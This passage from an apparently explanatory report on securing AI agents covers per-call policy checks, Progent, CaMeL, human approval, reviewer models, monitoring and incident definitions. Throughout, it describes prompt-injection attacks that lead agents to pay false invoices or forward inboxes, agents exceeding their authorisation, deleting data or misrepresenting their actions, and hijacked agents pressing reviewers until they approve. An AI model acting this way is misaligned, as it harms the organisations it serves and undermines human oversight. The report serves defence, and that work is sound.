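Developers may also bypass the approved environment by running another copy of the agent. Anthropic notes that a standard developer container is only a convention, because Claude Code does not require one. Application control can help by blocking copies of the agent outside the approved container or virtual machine.

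The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly testing whether agents can get around communication barriers and other safeguards. Specialists should run these tests in an environment with no real credentials or route to live systems, because the agent may succeed. They should also monitor from outside the sandbox for refused connections and unexpected network traffic, and be able to shut down the whole environment without the agent's cooperation.

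## How can each action be checked before it is carried out?

A component between the model and its tools can check every tool call against written rules, then allow the call, refuse it or send it to a person. On one benchmark, such checks cut the success rate of prompt injection from about 40 per cent to 1 per cent. They do not prevent unwise actions that the rules permit, and strict versions stop agents from finishing some legitimate tasks.

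A sandbox and a valid token cannot replace this check, because the invoice agent needs access to the accounting system to do its job. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it may take there.

### From proposed call to execution

The component that makes the decision is the policy decision point, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend for every request. For a payment, the sequence could run like this:

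1. The model returns a tool call that names the payment tool and gives a supplier, an amount and an invoice number.
2. The agent's software holds the call and sends it to the policy decision point, along with the identities of the agent and the finance officer.
3. The policy decision point looks up the facts its rules need, such as whether the supplier is on the organisation's register.
4. It answers "allow", "refuse" or "ask a person", and logs the answer.
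5. If the answer is "allow", the credential broker attaches the credential and sends the call exactly as the policy decision point saw it.
6. If the answer is "refuse", the software gives the model the reason, and the model can try something else.

The broker is a good place to enforce the result of the check because it holds the credential. If the agent had its own key to the accounting system, a script it wrote could make a payment without any check.

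The check has to run outside the model, because text that causes a model to make a payment can also cause it to classify the payment as permitted. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a very small test in which attackers extracted data in all five trials when the only defence was a warning in the prompt, and in none of five when the rules were enforced outside the model.

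*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) summarises earlier tests in which attackers who adapted to a particular defence usually got past filters and model-based defences.

### Tools, arguments and sources of data

Suppose the organisation lets the agent pay an invoice only under this rule:

allow payment = supplier on register AND amount ≤ $5,000 AND invoice matched

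An invoice is matched if its supplier and amount agree with an open purchase order. The agent proposes three payments.

| Proposed call | On register? | At most $5,000? | Matched? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Brightway Cleaning $3,200 for invoice 2231 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Pay Brightway Cleaning $5,600 for invoice 2240 | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Pay Northgate Services $1,900 for invoice 77 | No | Yes | No | Refuse |

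The policy decision point should compare the invoice with the purchase order itself. If it relied on the model's output to decide whether an invoice matched, hostile text could cause it to approve a false invoice.

An allow list of tools would have let all three payments through, because each uses the permitted payment tool. The limits on arguments stopped two of them. But an argument can look correct and still come from an untrusted source. If the payment tool also accepts a bank account number, a format check can confirm that it has the right length, but an attacker's account number would pass too. A rule about the source of the data would accept an account number only from the supplier register and reject one from an email.

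In data-flow control, the software labels each value with its origin, carries the label through any calculation, and checks the label before a tool uses the value.

To measure how much each kind of check adds, Aljumaily and colleagues wrote 33 variants of attacks that would cause harm if nothing stopped them, and counted how many each check would let through.

| Check | Attack variants allowed, out of 33 |
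|---|---|
| Allow list of tools | 27 |
| Simple checks on arguments | 18 |
| Hardened checks on arguments | 6 |
| Permissions tied to the task, plus a rule on where confidential data may go | 1 |

The gap between 18 and 6 comes from how carefully the programmer wrote the checks. For example, a check that only tests whether an email address ends in "example.com" would also accept one at "attacker-example.com". The same researchers wrote both the attacks and the checks, so another organisation's figures could be quite different, but the ranking is likely to stay the same.

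### Why a check at start-up goes stale

Suppose the agent starts at 9:00 and loads a list of suppliers it may pay, including Brightway Cleaning. At 11:00, Brightway reports that someone has broken into its email account, and the finance team suspends the company on the supplier register. At 14:00, the agent proposes a payment to Brightway.

| When the organisation checks | Information used at 14:00 | Decision |
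|---|---|---|
| Once, at start-up | The 9:00 list, with Brightway approved | Allow |
| At every call | The current register, with Brightway suspended | Refuse |

A person's approval can become outdated in the same way. If the finance officer approves a payment at 10:00 and the agent changes the amount at 10:05, the approval should no longer count. The organisation can tie each approval to the exact call that the person saw and set it to expire.

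Checking every call also makes the agent depend on the policy decision point. While that component is down, the software should refuse payments, in line with the joint guidance's advice that agents stop and escalate when in doubt.

### Rules written for each task

Staff can write payment rules in advance because the task is the same every day, but they cannot do this for every request that a general assistant receives. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules for each task and ordinary software enforces them. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, depending on the call's arguments. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows.

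In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. The rule-writing model sees only the user's request, so no attacker has influenced it yet. Its rules allow one action, a search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes new rules that let the agent read messages and post to Slack. These rules expand the agent's permissions, so they need approval.
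3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model now restricts Slack posts to that name. This only narrows the permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If the rule-writing model falls for this and proposes to allow outgoing email, that is another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, distinguishes expansions from narrowings. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect without approval only if:

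A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

In other words, the old rules must already allow every call that the new rules allow.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace described earlier, and on ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent. The attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, while agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In these tests, the researchers deliberately approved every expansion without review. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to zero.

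Most of the protection came from the rules the model wrote before the agent read any outside text. Those rules cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent without any updates.

Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only calls the task requires, such as hostile text that makes a shopping agent prefer one seller's product. It also does not protect the agent's written answers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in tool results may lead the update process to loosen the rules. The solver reveals such a change, but someone still has to reject it.

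### Plans that outside text cannot change

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) proposes CaMeL, a more restrictive design from Google DeepMind. CaMeL divides the work between two models (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). In the invoice task, a privileged model would see only the finance officer's request and write a short program to find the invoice, extract the total, compare it with the purchase order, and create a payment entry if they match. A quarantined model, which has no tools, would read the contractor's email and return the total.

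Ordinary software runs the program, labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks those labels against a policy before each tool call. An instruction in the email to pay somebody else cannot add a payment to the program, because the model that wrote the program never receives the email. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), outside data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but cannot create a new one.

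The email can still supply a false total, so CaMeL also needs rules about data. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule that blocks a money transfer if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. Applied literally, this rule would block every invoice payment, because the supplier always states the amount. The organisation therefore needs an exception for amounts that match a purchase order. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls such an exception "endorsement", in which a policy lets less trusted data influence a protected decision.

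Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks, against 84 per cent for an undefended system. The losses were much larger on some tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed only 7 of 21 Slack tasks with its data policies on. TypeGuard, a similar system, fell from 15 tasks to 8 when its policies were on. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* adds that tracking data flow slows agents substantially, which matters most when a user is waiting for an answer.

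In 2026, Nikolaou and colleagues extended these ideas with CaMeLoT, which checks the whole program before it starts. For example, a security agent might be allowed to disconnect a computer only after the incident response team approves. CaMeL would detect a missing approval when it reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT would reject the plan before any of it ran and give the model feedback on what to fix. It may also reject some safe plans, because it simplifies loops to analyse them.

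*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to agents that operate a desktop by clicking and typing. The planning model cannot see the screen, so it has to plan for every situation the agent might meet. Its plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 in AgentDojo. Attackers could still mislead the agent while it followed its plan, for example with an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice and made the agent click through to an attacker's website. A data policy is little help here because a click on a point on the screen has no fixed meaning for a rule to check.

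Aljumaily and colleagues ran their strictest check with two small open models from the Qwen2.5 family. The models often proposed the attacker's action, but the check stopped most of these calls.

| System | Test | Attack success | Legitimate tasks | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% before, 1.0% after | About the same | 6% of rule updates need approval |
| Progent | ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% before, 3.9% after | About the same | Extra model calls to write and update rules |
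| CaMeL | AgentDojo | By design, outside text cannot add a step | 77%, against 84% undefended | Slower; developers have to rebuild the agent around it |
| CaMeL for desktop agents | OSWorld, a set of computer tasks | By design, outside text cannot add a step | Up to 57% of leading models' performance | Much longer plans |
| Strictest check of Aljumaily and colleagues | 13 task types, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Proposed in 64% of attacks, allowed in 1.3% | 98% in simulation | Staff have to define permissions for each task |
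| Same | Same tasks, Qwen2.5 7B | Proposed in 84% of attacks, allowed in 7.7% | 98% in simulation | Same |

These results can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests used different models and attacks. Progent's figures are rates measured against particular attacks, so a more skilled attacker might succeed more often. CaMeL's guarantee does not depend on the attacker's skill, but it covers only the sequence of actions, not the truth of the data.

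### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets out a simpler test, which an organisation can apply before it builds any of this. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

The invoice agent has all three, since it reads contractors' emails, can see financial records and creates payment entries. The organisation could remove any one of them.

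| Property removed | Change to the invoice agent | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Suppliers enter invoices in a form that accepts only numbers and dates | The agent cannot deal with notes or unusual invoices |
| Sensitive access | The agent works on invented records | It is useful only for testing |
| Ability to change or send things | The agent compares the amounts and the finance officer creates the entry | The officer has to act on every invoice |

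Meta says an agent that needs all three properties should not work on its own and requires human approval or another reliable check. An agent can also change which properties it has during a session. For instance, it could research a question on the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal records.

The rule is easy to remember and helps developers spot the most dangerous designs early. But Meta acknowledges that it addresses only the worst effects of prompt injection. A coding agent that reads nothing from strangers can satisfy the rule and still delete a live database by mistake, much as Replit's agent did. An agent can also give its user a false answer even if it can't send or change anything.

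### Which actions need a person

Human approval works best for the few actions that are both serious and hard to undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by impact and reversibility. The software first blocks any action that a rule forbids, then allows any that a rule permits, and sends the rest to a person for approval.

| Action | Impact | Can staff undo it? | Decision |
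|---|---|---|---|
| Read a purchase order | Low | Nothing to undo | Allow |
| Create a matched payment entry of up to $5,000 | Moderate | Yes, until the money leaves | Allow |
| Create a matched payment entry above $5,000 | High | Yes, until the money leaves | Ask a person |
| Change a supplier's bank details | High | Not after a payment has gone to the wrong account | Refuse |

Here the organisation has softened its earlier rule, so the $5,600 payment to Brightway would go to the finance officer instead of failing outright.

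The organisation, not the agent, should set these rules, as the joint guidance recommends. Leaving them to individual users is also risky. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote their own rules in advance blocked less overreach than people who approved actions as they arose, by 25 percentage points. That figure comes from an initial sample of 94 participants, only 16 of whom wrote rules.

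The threshold for approval determines the workload. Suppose an agent makes 400 calls a day and the rules classify 2 per cent of them as high-impact:

400 × 0.02 = 8 approvals a day

Suppose an agent makes 400 calls and a threshold sends 2 per cent of them, or eight, to a person for approval. At three minutes each, the eight approvals would take 24 minutes. A threshold that caught 10 per cent would produce 40 approvals and take two hours, and reviewing all 400 calls would take 20 hours. With the 2 per cent threshold, 392 calls go ahead without human review, so the organisation should regularly check a sample of them for misclassified actions.

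### How often people approve

People approve almost everything that agents ask for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. These rates do not prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless.

Better evidence comes from a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and saw one clearly dangerous command among their approval prompts. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. Anthropic published the study to support a product that replaces these prompts. The testers also had none of their own code at stake, so people may be more careful at work.

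Participants in the study of user-written rules did better, but those who approved actions as they arose still accepted 40.3 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, so neither rate applies to approvals in general.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. Some users had turned off approval prompts, and others saw a command but not its effect. For example, a person who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever code that file contains.

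*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come more from fatigue and pressure to deliver than from trust. It recommends that approval prompts show whether the user can undo the action. A payment prompt could show the supplier, the amount, the matching purchase order and when the money will leave.

Organisations can also ask for approval of a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of Devin, which asks for approval of the plan and then of the finished code. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests. They may reject plans because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger, but they are at least reading the plans.

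A hijacked agent may also keep asking until someone gives in. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a fully compromised model that faced human reviewers but no fixed rules, and it got a severe action approved in every run. Limiting the number of requests per task, and automatically refusing any beyond the limit, restored some protection. In the simulation, human review of severe actions added nothing when strict rules already blocked them, but having people review smaller actions after the agent had read untrusted text reduced average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale. The researchers assumed how reviewers would behave, so these results need testing with real people.

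### A second model, reversible actions and rate limits

Organisations can supplement human approval in three other ways.

| Measure | Use in the invoice task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a second model | It compares each payment with the officer's request | It misses some harmful actions and blocks some harmless ones |
| Reversible actions | Entries wait until 17:00, and staff can delete them before then | Nobody can take back data that has left the organisation |
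| Rate limits | The agent can create at most ten payments a day | A single harmful payment can still get through |

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example of review by a second model. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. This makes it harder for the agent, or an attacker using a web page, to persuade the reviewer to approve an action. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software hands control to a person.

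In Anthropic's original evaluation, the reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In these cases, it usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. It also blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary calls by mistake, or one or two a day for an agent that makes 400 calls a day. In the later study with paid testers, it caught 89 per cent of the dangerous commands.

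The second model does much better than the testers on these figures, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In an independent test of prompt injection that Anthropic commissioned, 19.03 per cent of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 5.83 per cent succeeded with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded without it, so the test could hardly measure how much Anthropic's reviewer helped.

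Reversible actions and rate limits work even if nobody recognises an attack. With the $5,000 rule in place, a limit of ten payments a day caps the loss at $50,000 a day, whatever the agent has read. The right limit depends on normal use. For example, an agent that usually creates six payments a day has little need for a limit of 100.

### When strict rules make an agent less useful

Whoever writes the rules has to anticipate what an agent will need, but organisations buy agents partly to handle requests that nobody anticipated. The Slack results above show how much strict data policies can reduce an agent's usefulness. The checks in *Bounded Agents* (2026) reduced usefulness on AgentDojo by 8.6 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6, even when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions.

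The objection is strongest when the instructions are in untrusted text. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a customer's email requests, nobody can decide the steps before the agent reads the email. *The LLMbda Calculus* identifies three AgentDojo banking tasks that have this problem because they require the agent to act on the contents of an untrusted file.

A blocked call does not have to end the task. Progent gives the agent the reason for the block, so the agent can look for another way to finish. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes two more recent systems that go further. Prudentia accounts for the policy's limits when planning the task, and APPA can continue the work in an isolated branch after a block.

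Rules can also be loosened during a task without being loosened for everyone. Only 6 per cent of Progent's updates on AgentDojo loosened the rules, so a person would have had few to approve. Approval helps only if that person reads the requests, which the approval figures give some reason to doubt.

An organisation can also reserve strict rules for actions that affect something outside the sandbox. The agent that investigates rising supplier costs could search approved records and run calculations freely, as long as it cannot pay anyone or send the records elsewhere. The payment rule would barely restrict the invoice agent, because its work rarely changes. An assistant that must follow strangers' instructions across many systems is much harder to secure, because any rule loose enough for the task may also allow an attack. The organisation could divide that job among several agents with fewer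 permissions, or have the assistant prepare actions for a person to carry out.

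## Which risks remain when every baseline control is in place?

An agent can still cause harm even when it has its own identity, short-lived tokens, approved programs, a sandbox and a check on every tool call. It can combine permitted actions into a result that nobody would have allowed, and it can behave differently after its provider updates the model. Afterwards, the organisation may be unable to tell why the agent acted as it did, and the official definition of an incident may not cover what happened.

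### Permitted actions with a harmful result

Suppose a company maintains stairlifts, and a customer reports a broken one. A support officer asks an agent to arrange a replacement part. The agent proposes three tool calls.

| Proposed call | What the policy decision point finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's record | The officer and the agent may both open it | Allow |
| Save a summary of the case | The agent may create files in its workspace | Allow |
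| Email the summary to the parts supplier | The supplier is on the approved list | Allow |

The record also mentions the customer's illness and a hospital stay until Friday, and the model puts both in the summary. The supplier now knows that the customer is ill and away from home. Nobody attacked the agent, and every call was within its permissions.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call this a cumulative authorisation failure. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hostile text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report and then ask to send the report to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right.

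The best available answer is a form of data-flow control that follows information from one call to the next. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor in which each new file inherits the sources of everything the agent read to make it:

sources(summary) ⊇ sources(customer record) ∪ sources(parts order)

The summary therefore still counts as customer data when the agent tries to email it. If the monitor lacks the evidence to trace a file, it reports "unknown", and the software blocks the action. On the researchers' own benchmark, the monitor detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. Blocking what it flagged cut harmful effects from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent for one agent. However, because the method is deliberately cautious, a summary that contained only the part number would also inherit the record's restrictions, so a strict rule could block a harmless email.

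The researchers also tested whether people notice these failures. They divided 80 unpaid volunteers into four groups, gave each group a different approval screen, and asked them to approve or reject agents' requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
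| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of rearranging that information is uncertain, because the 95 per cent interval ranges from a fall of 19.7 points in harmful approvals to a rise of 3.8. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

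In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran a live agent 60 times. In 22 runs, each of the agent's actions was permitted, but together they went beyond what the user had consented to. A guard that only compared actions with the user's intent did not measurably reduce these failures, but one that considered the actions together eliminated them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every type of failure in a separate offline test, so the choice of model also matters.

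### A leak that no single run reveals

Some leaks are undetectable even for a monitor with access to the whole task. Suppose the stairlift agent is allowed to tell the supplier which days the customer is free, but not why the customer is busy on the other days.

| | Free days | Reason Monday is busy | Day the agent offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | Tuesday and Thursday | Work | Tuesday |
| Run B | Tuesday and Thursday | Hospital treatment | Thursday |

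Either email is harmless on its own, but if the agent regularly offers Thursday after hospital treatment, its choice of day reveals the treatment. The rule forbids a difference between runs, so any single run complies with it. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never blocks a compliant run cannot detect this kind of leak, however capable the monitor is.

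They also asked nine language models to judge an example. The models almost always approved the actions when they saw them one at a time, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together. None of the six commercial or research guardrails they surveyed compares runs. Comparing runs would not fully solve the problem, because a model's choices vary by chance and a monitor would need many runs to distinguish a leak from a coincidence.

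Withholding the reason from the agent is simpler. If the calendar tool returns only "free" or "busy", the agent cannot reveal why the customer is unavailable. This works when the task does not need the sensitive information.

### When the provider changes the model

An organisation can approve one version of an agent's software and keep it unchanged, but the model often runs on the provider's computers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers update models, the systems that run them and safety policies without changing the address that customers' software calls. Application control and access checks do not detect these updates because the agent's program, identity and permissions stay the same. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that customers may not receive the model named in compliance documents.

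A model's behaviour can change greatly while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A provider can switch a model name to a newer version, so customers should request a dated version where one is available.

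Even a dated model version may change over time. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that one dated version of GPT-4o gave opposite results in May and June 2026. The researchers confirmed that they had used the same procedure and model name, and inferred that the provider had updated the model without announcing it. This is a reason to keep testing dated versions, but it doesn't prove that providers alter them, because the researchers had eight runs from each month and no direct evidence of an update.

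Organisations can detect some changes by sending a fixed set of requests to the old and new versions. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure:

drift = requests with a different outcome ÷ requests tested

An outcome here is a broad category, such as answering, refusing, asking a person or authorising an action. If 18 of 200 requests have a different outcome, drift is 9 per cent. Staff would inspect those 18, since some changes may be improvements.

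Some of the measured drift between versions may also be chance. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites 2023 measurements in which an unchanged version disagreed with its own earlier answers 2.8 per cent of the time in one case and 7.0 per cent in another. The organisation should therefore first run the old version against itself to learn how much variation is normal. The drift measure also misses changes within a category. If both versions create a payment entry but the new one picks the wrong supplier, measured drift is zero, so the tests need to score correctness too.

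*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its provider releases a new model version, and reinstating it only after it passes fresh tests. This is sensible for an agent that can make payments, but it depends on the organisation knowing about the release. To catch unannounced changes, the organisation would have to repeat a small set of tests regularly, and the agent could still act on a changed model between tests.

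The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rollback to known-good behaviour. An organisation can roll back its own instructions and tools, and a model it hosts itself. It can roll back a provider's model only while the provider still offers the old version, so it should ask how long that will be. The agencies give no evidence of how well rollback works in practice. Staying on an old version also has a drawback, since newer models have generally been more resistant to prompt injection.

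### What a log leaves unexplained

The log of the stairlift email could accurately record the agent, the officer, the tool, the recipient and the fact that the policy allowed the call. These details would still be consistent with several explanations for the email.

| Possible explanation | What an investigator would need |
|---|---|
| The officer asked for a full account of the case | The officer's original request |
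| A note in the customer's record contained a hostile instruction | The exact text the model received, and the source of each part |
| The agent's memory contained a false rule that suppliers need the full history | The memory entry, when the agent saved it and what it had read |
| The model included more than it needed to | Results from repeated runs with the same input |

Problems caused by an agent's memory are particularly hard to investigate. In its response to CAISI's request for comment, Anthropic (2026) warns that an agent can save a mistaken inference, or content planted by an attacker, and rely on it much later. By then, the organisation's filters may have cleared the original text, and the agent's action looks like the result of normal reasoning from trusted information.

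Organisations should log the model's inputs, the memory entries it used and the model version, in addition to the tool calls and outputs specified in the ISM. These logs would also contain the customer's medical details, so the organisation would have to restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them. According to Wallsten and Lam, several organisations told CAISI that logging standards for agents are underdeveloped.

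An agent's stated reasons are not enough to establish why it acted. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions, and Hossain and colleagues built their monitor to ignore the agent's own account. An explanation can still give investigators a lead, especially if it conflicts with the recorded actions.

Replaying the task once is also unreliable, because the same prompt can produce different actions. Investigators could instead replay it 50 times with the suspicious note and 50 times without it, in a sandbox that cannot send email. If the summary mentioned the illness in 40 runs with the note and 2 without, the note would be the likely cause. This test requires access to the same version of the model, and it still would not prove what happened in the original run.

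### What behavioural monitoring can catch

Behavioural monitoring compares an agent's activity with a record of its normal behaviour, then raises an alert or pauses the agent when the two differ. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the software trade group BSA recommends monitoring agents in real time and considers them hard to control with fixed rules because their behaviour varies. Wallsten and Lam report that Elastic, which sells monitoring software, proposes isolating suspicious agents and reversing their actions before the damage spreads.

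Monitoring for unusual behaviour could catch an agent that usually reads 20 customer records a day and suddenly reads 500. It would probably miss the stairlift email, because the agent emails suppliers every day. Normal behaviour is also hard to define because it varies. A narrow definition produces many false alarms, while a broad one lets a hijacked agent do more without being detected.

False alarms can overwhelm staff even when a monitor is fairly accurate. Suppose an agent makes 400 calls a day, and one call in 10,000 is harmful. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, then over 25 days it would produce:

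- True alerts: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9
- False alerts: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. Organisations could reserve automatic pauses for large departures from normal behaviour and use smaller ones to choose which records to review.

The better results from Hossain et al. and Pandey et al. come from monitors that enforce an explicit policy about data or consent, so they do not show that a monitor could learn the same limits by observing an agent. A model update can also make a learned record of normal behaviour obsolete. *Recursive Governance* warns that the monitor may then produce false alarms or, worse, appear to be working when it is not. It proposes discarding the old record and building a new one during re-testing.

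### When an authorised agent causes the incident

An organisation's response plan usually starts when somebody declares an incident, so the definition of an incident matters. US federal guidance takes its definition from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which governs information security in federal agencies. NIST's SP 800-61, a guide to incident response, applies that definition.

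Under this definition, an event must occur "without lawful authority" and must jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems. Anthropic told CAISI that the actions of an authorised agent may meet neither test. It argues that an agent acting against its operator's intentions arguably has lawful authority, because someone gave it access, and that the harm often lies in what the agent does in the world rather than in the state of any data.

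Its filing gives three examples:

- An agent receives an instruction to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a particular person. The user wants to delete only emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes those that fit either.
- An agent without access to email passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.
- An agent that cannot open the human resources system works out employees' salaries from budgets, public information and offer letters in shared storage.

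Anthropic says the salary case involves no technical breach of confidentiality, because the agent had permission to read every document. The email case supports Anthropic's argument less well, because deleting messages the user wanted to keep affects their availability. The email case would still not count as an incident, because an incident must occur without lawful authority.

Anthropic also notes that the seven example incidents in SP 800-61 all begin with "an attacker", and that its detection guidance covers signs such as unauthorised access and stolen credentials. Anthropic asks NIST to develop shared terms for harm caused by authorised agents rather than a rigid test, because whether an action counts as a failure can depend on the user's intentions and the consequences. Wallsten and Lam report that Microsoft also told CAISI that FISMA and SP 800-61 do not fit such cases, but they do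 not give Microsoft's reasoning.

NIST has begun to address the problem. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May 2026, proposed two categories of incident. The definition of AI cybersecurity incidents would keep the phrase "without lawful authority" and cover attacks such as prompt injection. AI-induced incidents would cover harm from an AI system's development, use or malfunction, including specification gaming.

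| Event | Likely category under the proposal |
|---|---|
| A hostile email makes an agent send out customer records | AI cybersecurity incident |
| An agent misreads a request and deletes too many emails | AI-induced incident |
| An agent works out salaries from documents it may read | AI-induced incident, if NIST counts the result as harm |

The second category would largely answer Anthropic's objection, but NIST may limit it. Raunak and Cihon say NIST's guidance would focus particularly on harm to national security and public safety, which could leave out a leaked salary or the stairlift customer's illness. At the same workshop, Nelson (2026) asked in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* which example incidents would justify changing SP 800-61 at all.

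Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services places more of the problem with organisations. In a NIST workshop programme (2026), he describes the steps in SP 800-61 as proven and says organisations are deploying AI faster than they update their response plans. He and Anthropic can both be right, because sound steps are little use if nobody thinks an event qualifies as an incident.

Without waiting for NIST, an organisation can define an internal incident as any agent action that causes harm or goes beyond what the user intended, even if the agent had permission. Each incident would start an investigation, but the definition would not change any legal duty to report. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) also recommends preparing a short-term containment plan for every AI system before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. For the stairlift agent, the plan could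 let it keep access to customer records but block all outgoing email.

### What repeated testing can certify

An assessor can check that an organisation has an agent register or a sandbox, and can test whether the sandbox blocks a forbidden connection. The agent's future behaviour is harder to assess, because the agent may pass a test and fail the same test an hour later.

A security test that runs each case only once could miss failures that occur on some runs but not others. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent through 32 scenarios five times each. The agent passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time. Both papers measured task completion rather than security.

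Agents also exceed their authority without an attacker. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that they did so in 19.2 per cent of tasks overall. Sometimes the agent also failed to complete the task, so a test that checks only the final result could miss the violation.

Repeated runs can put an upper limit on the failure rate. If an agent passes *n* independent runs without a failure, an assessor can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below:

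1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

A hundred clean runs therefore provide much less assurance than they seem to. If an agent handles 400 tasks a day, a 3 per cent failure rate would mean 12 failures daily. Wallsten and Lam report that researchers at Princeton want agents in critical infrastructure to be 99.9 to 99.999 per cent reliable. An assessor would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to support a claim of 99.9 per cent reliability, and about 300,000 to support a claim of 99.999 per cent.

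The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the agent's real work and that the model does not change. It does not cover attackers, who look for the unusual case that fails rather than choosing tasks at random. Repeated testing can certify that a particular version of an agent stayed below a stated failure rate on a stated kind of task, but not that the agent will never send out a customer's medical details.

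The controls around the model can offer firmer assurance. An assessor can bypass the model, send a forbidden payment to the policy decision point and confirm that it refuses. Ordinary software should give the same answer each time until somebody changes the rule, the software or its data. The assessment could therefore report a pass or fail for each fixed rule, and a failure rate for behaviour that depends on the model.

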